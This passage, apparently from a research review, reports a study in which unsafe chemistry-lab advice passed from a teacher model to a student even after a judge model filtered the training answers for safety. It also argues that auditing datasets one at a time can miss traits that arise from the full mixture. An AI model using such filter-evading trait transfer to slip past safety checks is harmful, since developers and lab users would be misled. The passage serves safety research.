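Filtering for safe content can also fail to prevent transfer. In *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an automated research system trained a teacher to give unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories, then kept only the answers that another model judged safe. A student trained on those answers gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of questions that combined text and images, compared with 20.3% before training and 18.3% for a control student. The data were on the same subject as the trait, so the answers may have contained faint signs of carelessness that the judge missed.

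Checking each dataset separately may also miss a trait, because a test student trained on one dataset may behave normally even if the developer's full mixture would produce it. The audit therefore has to include a model trained on that mixture.
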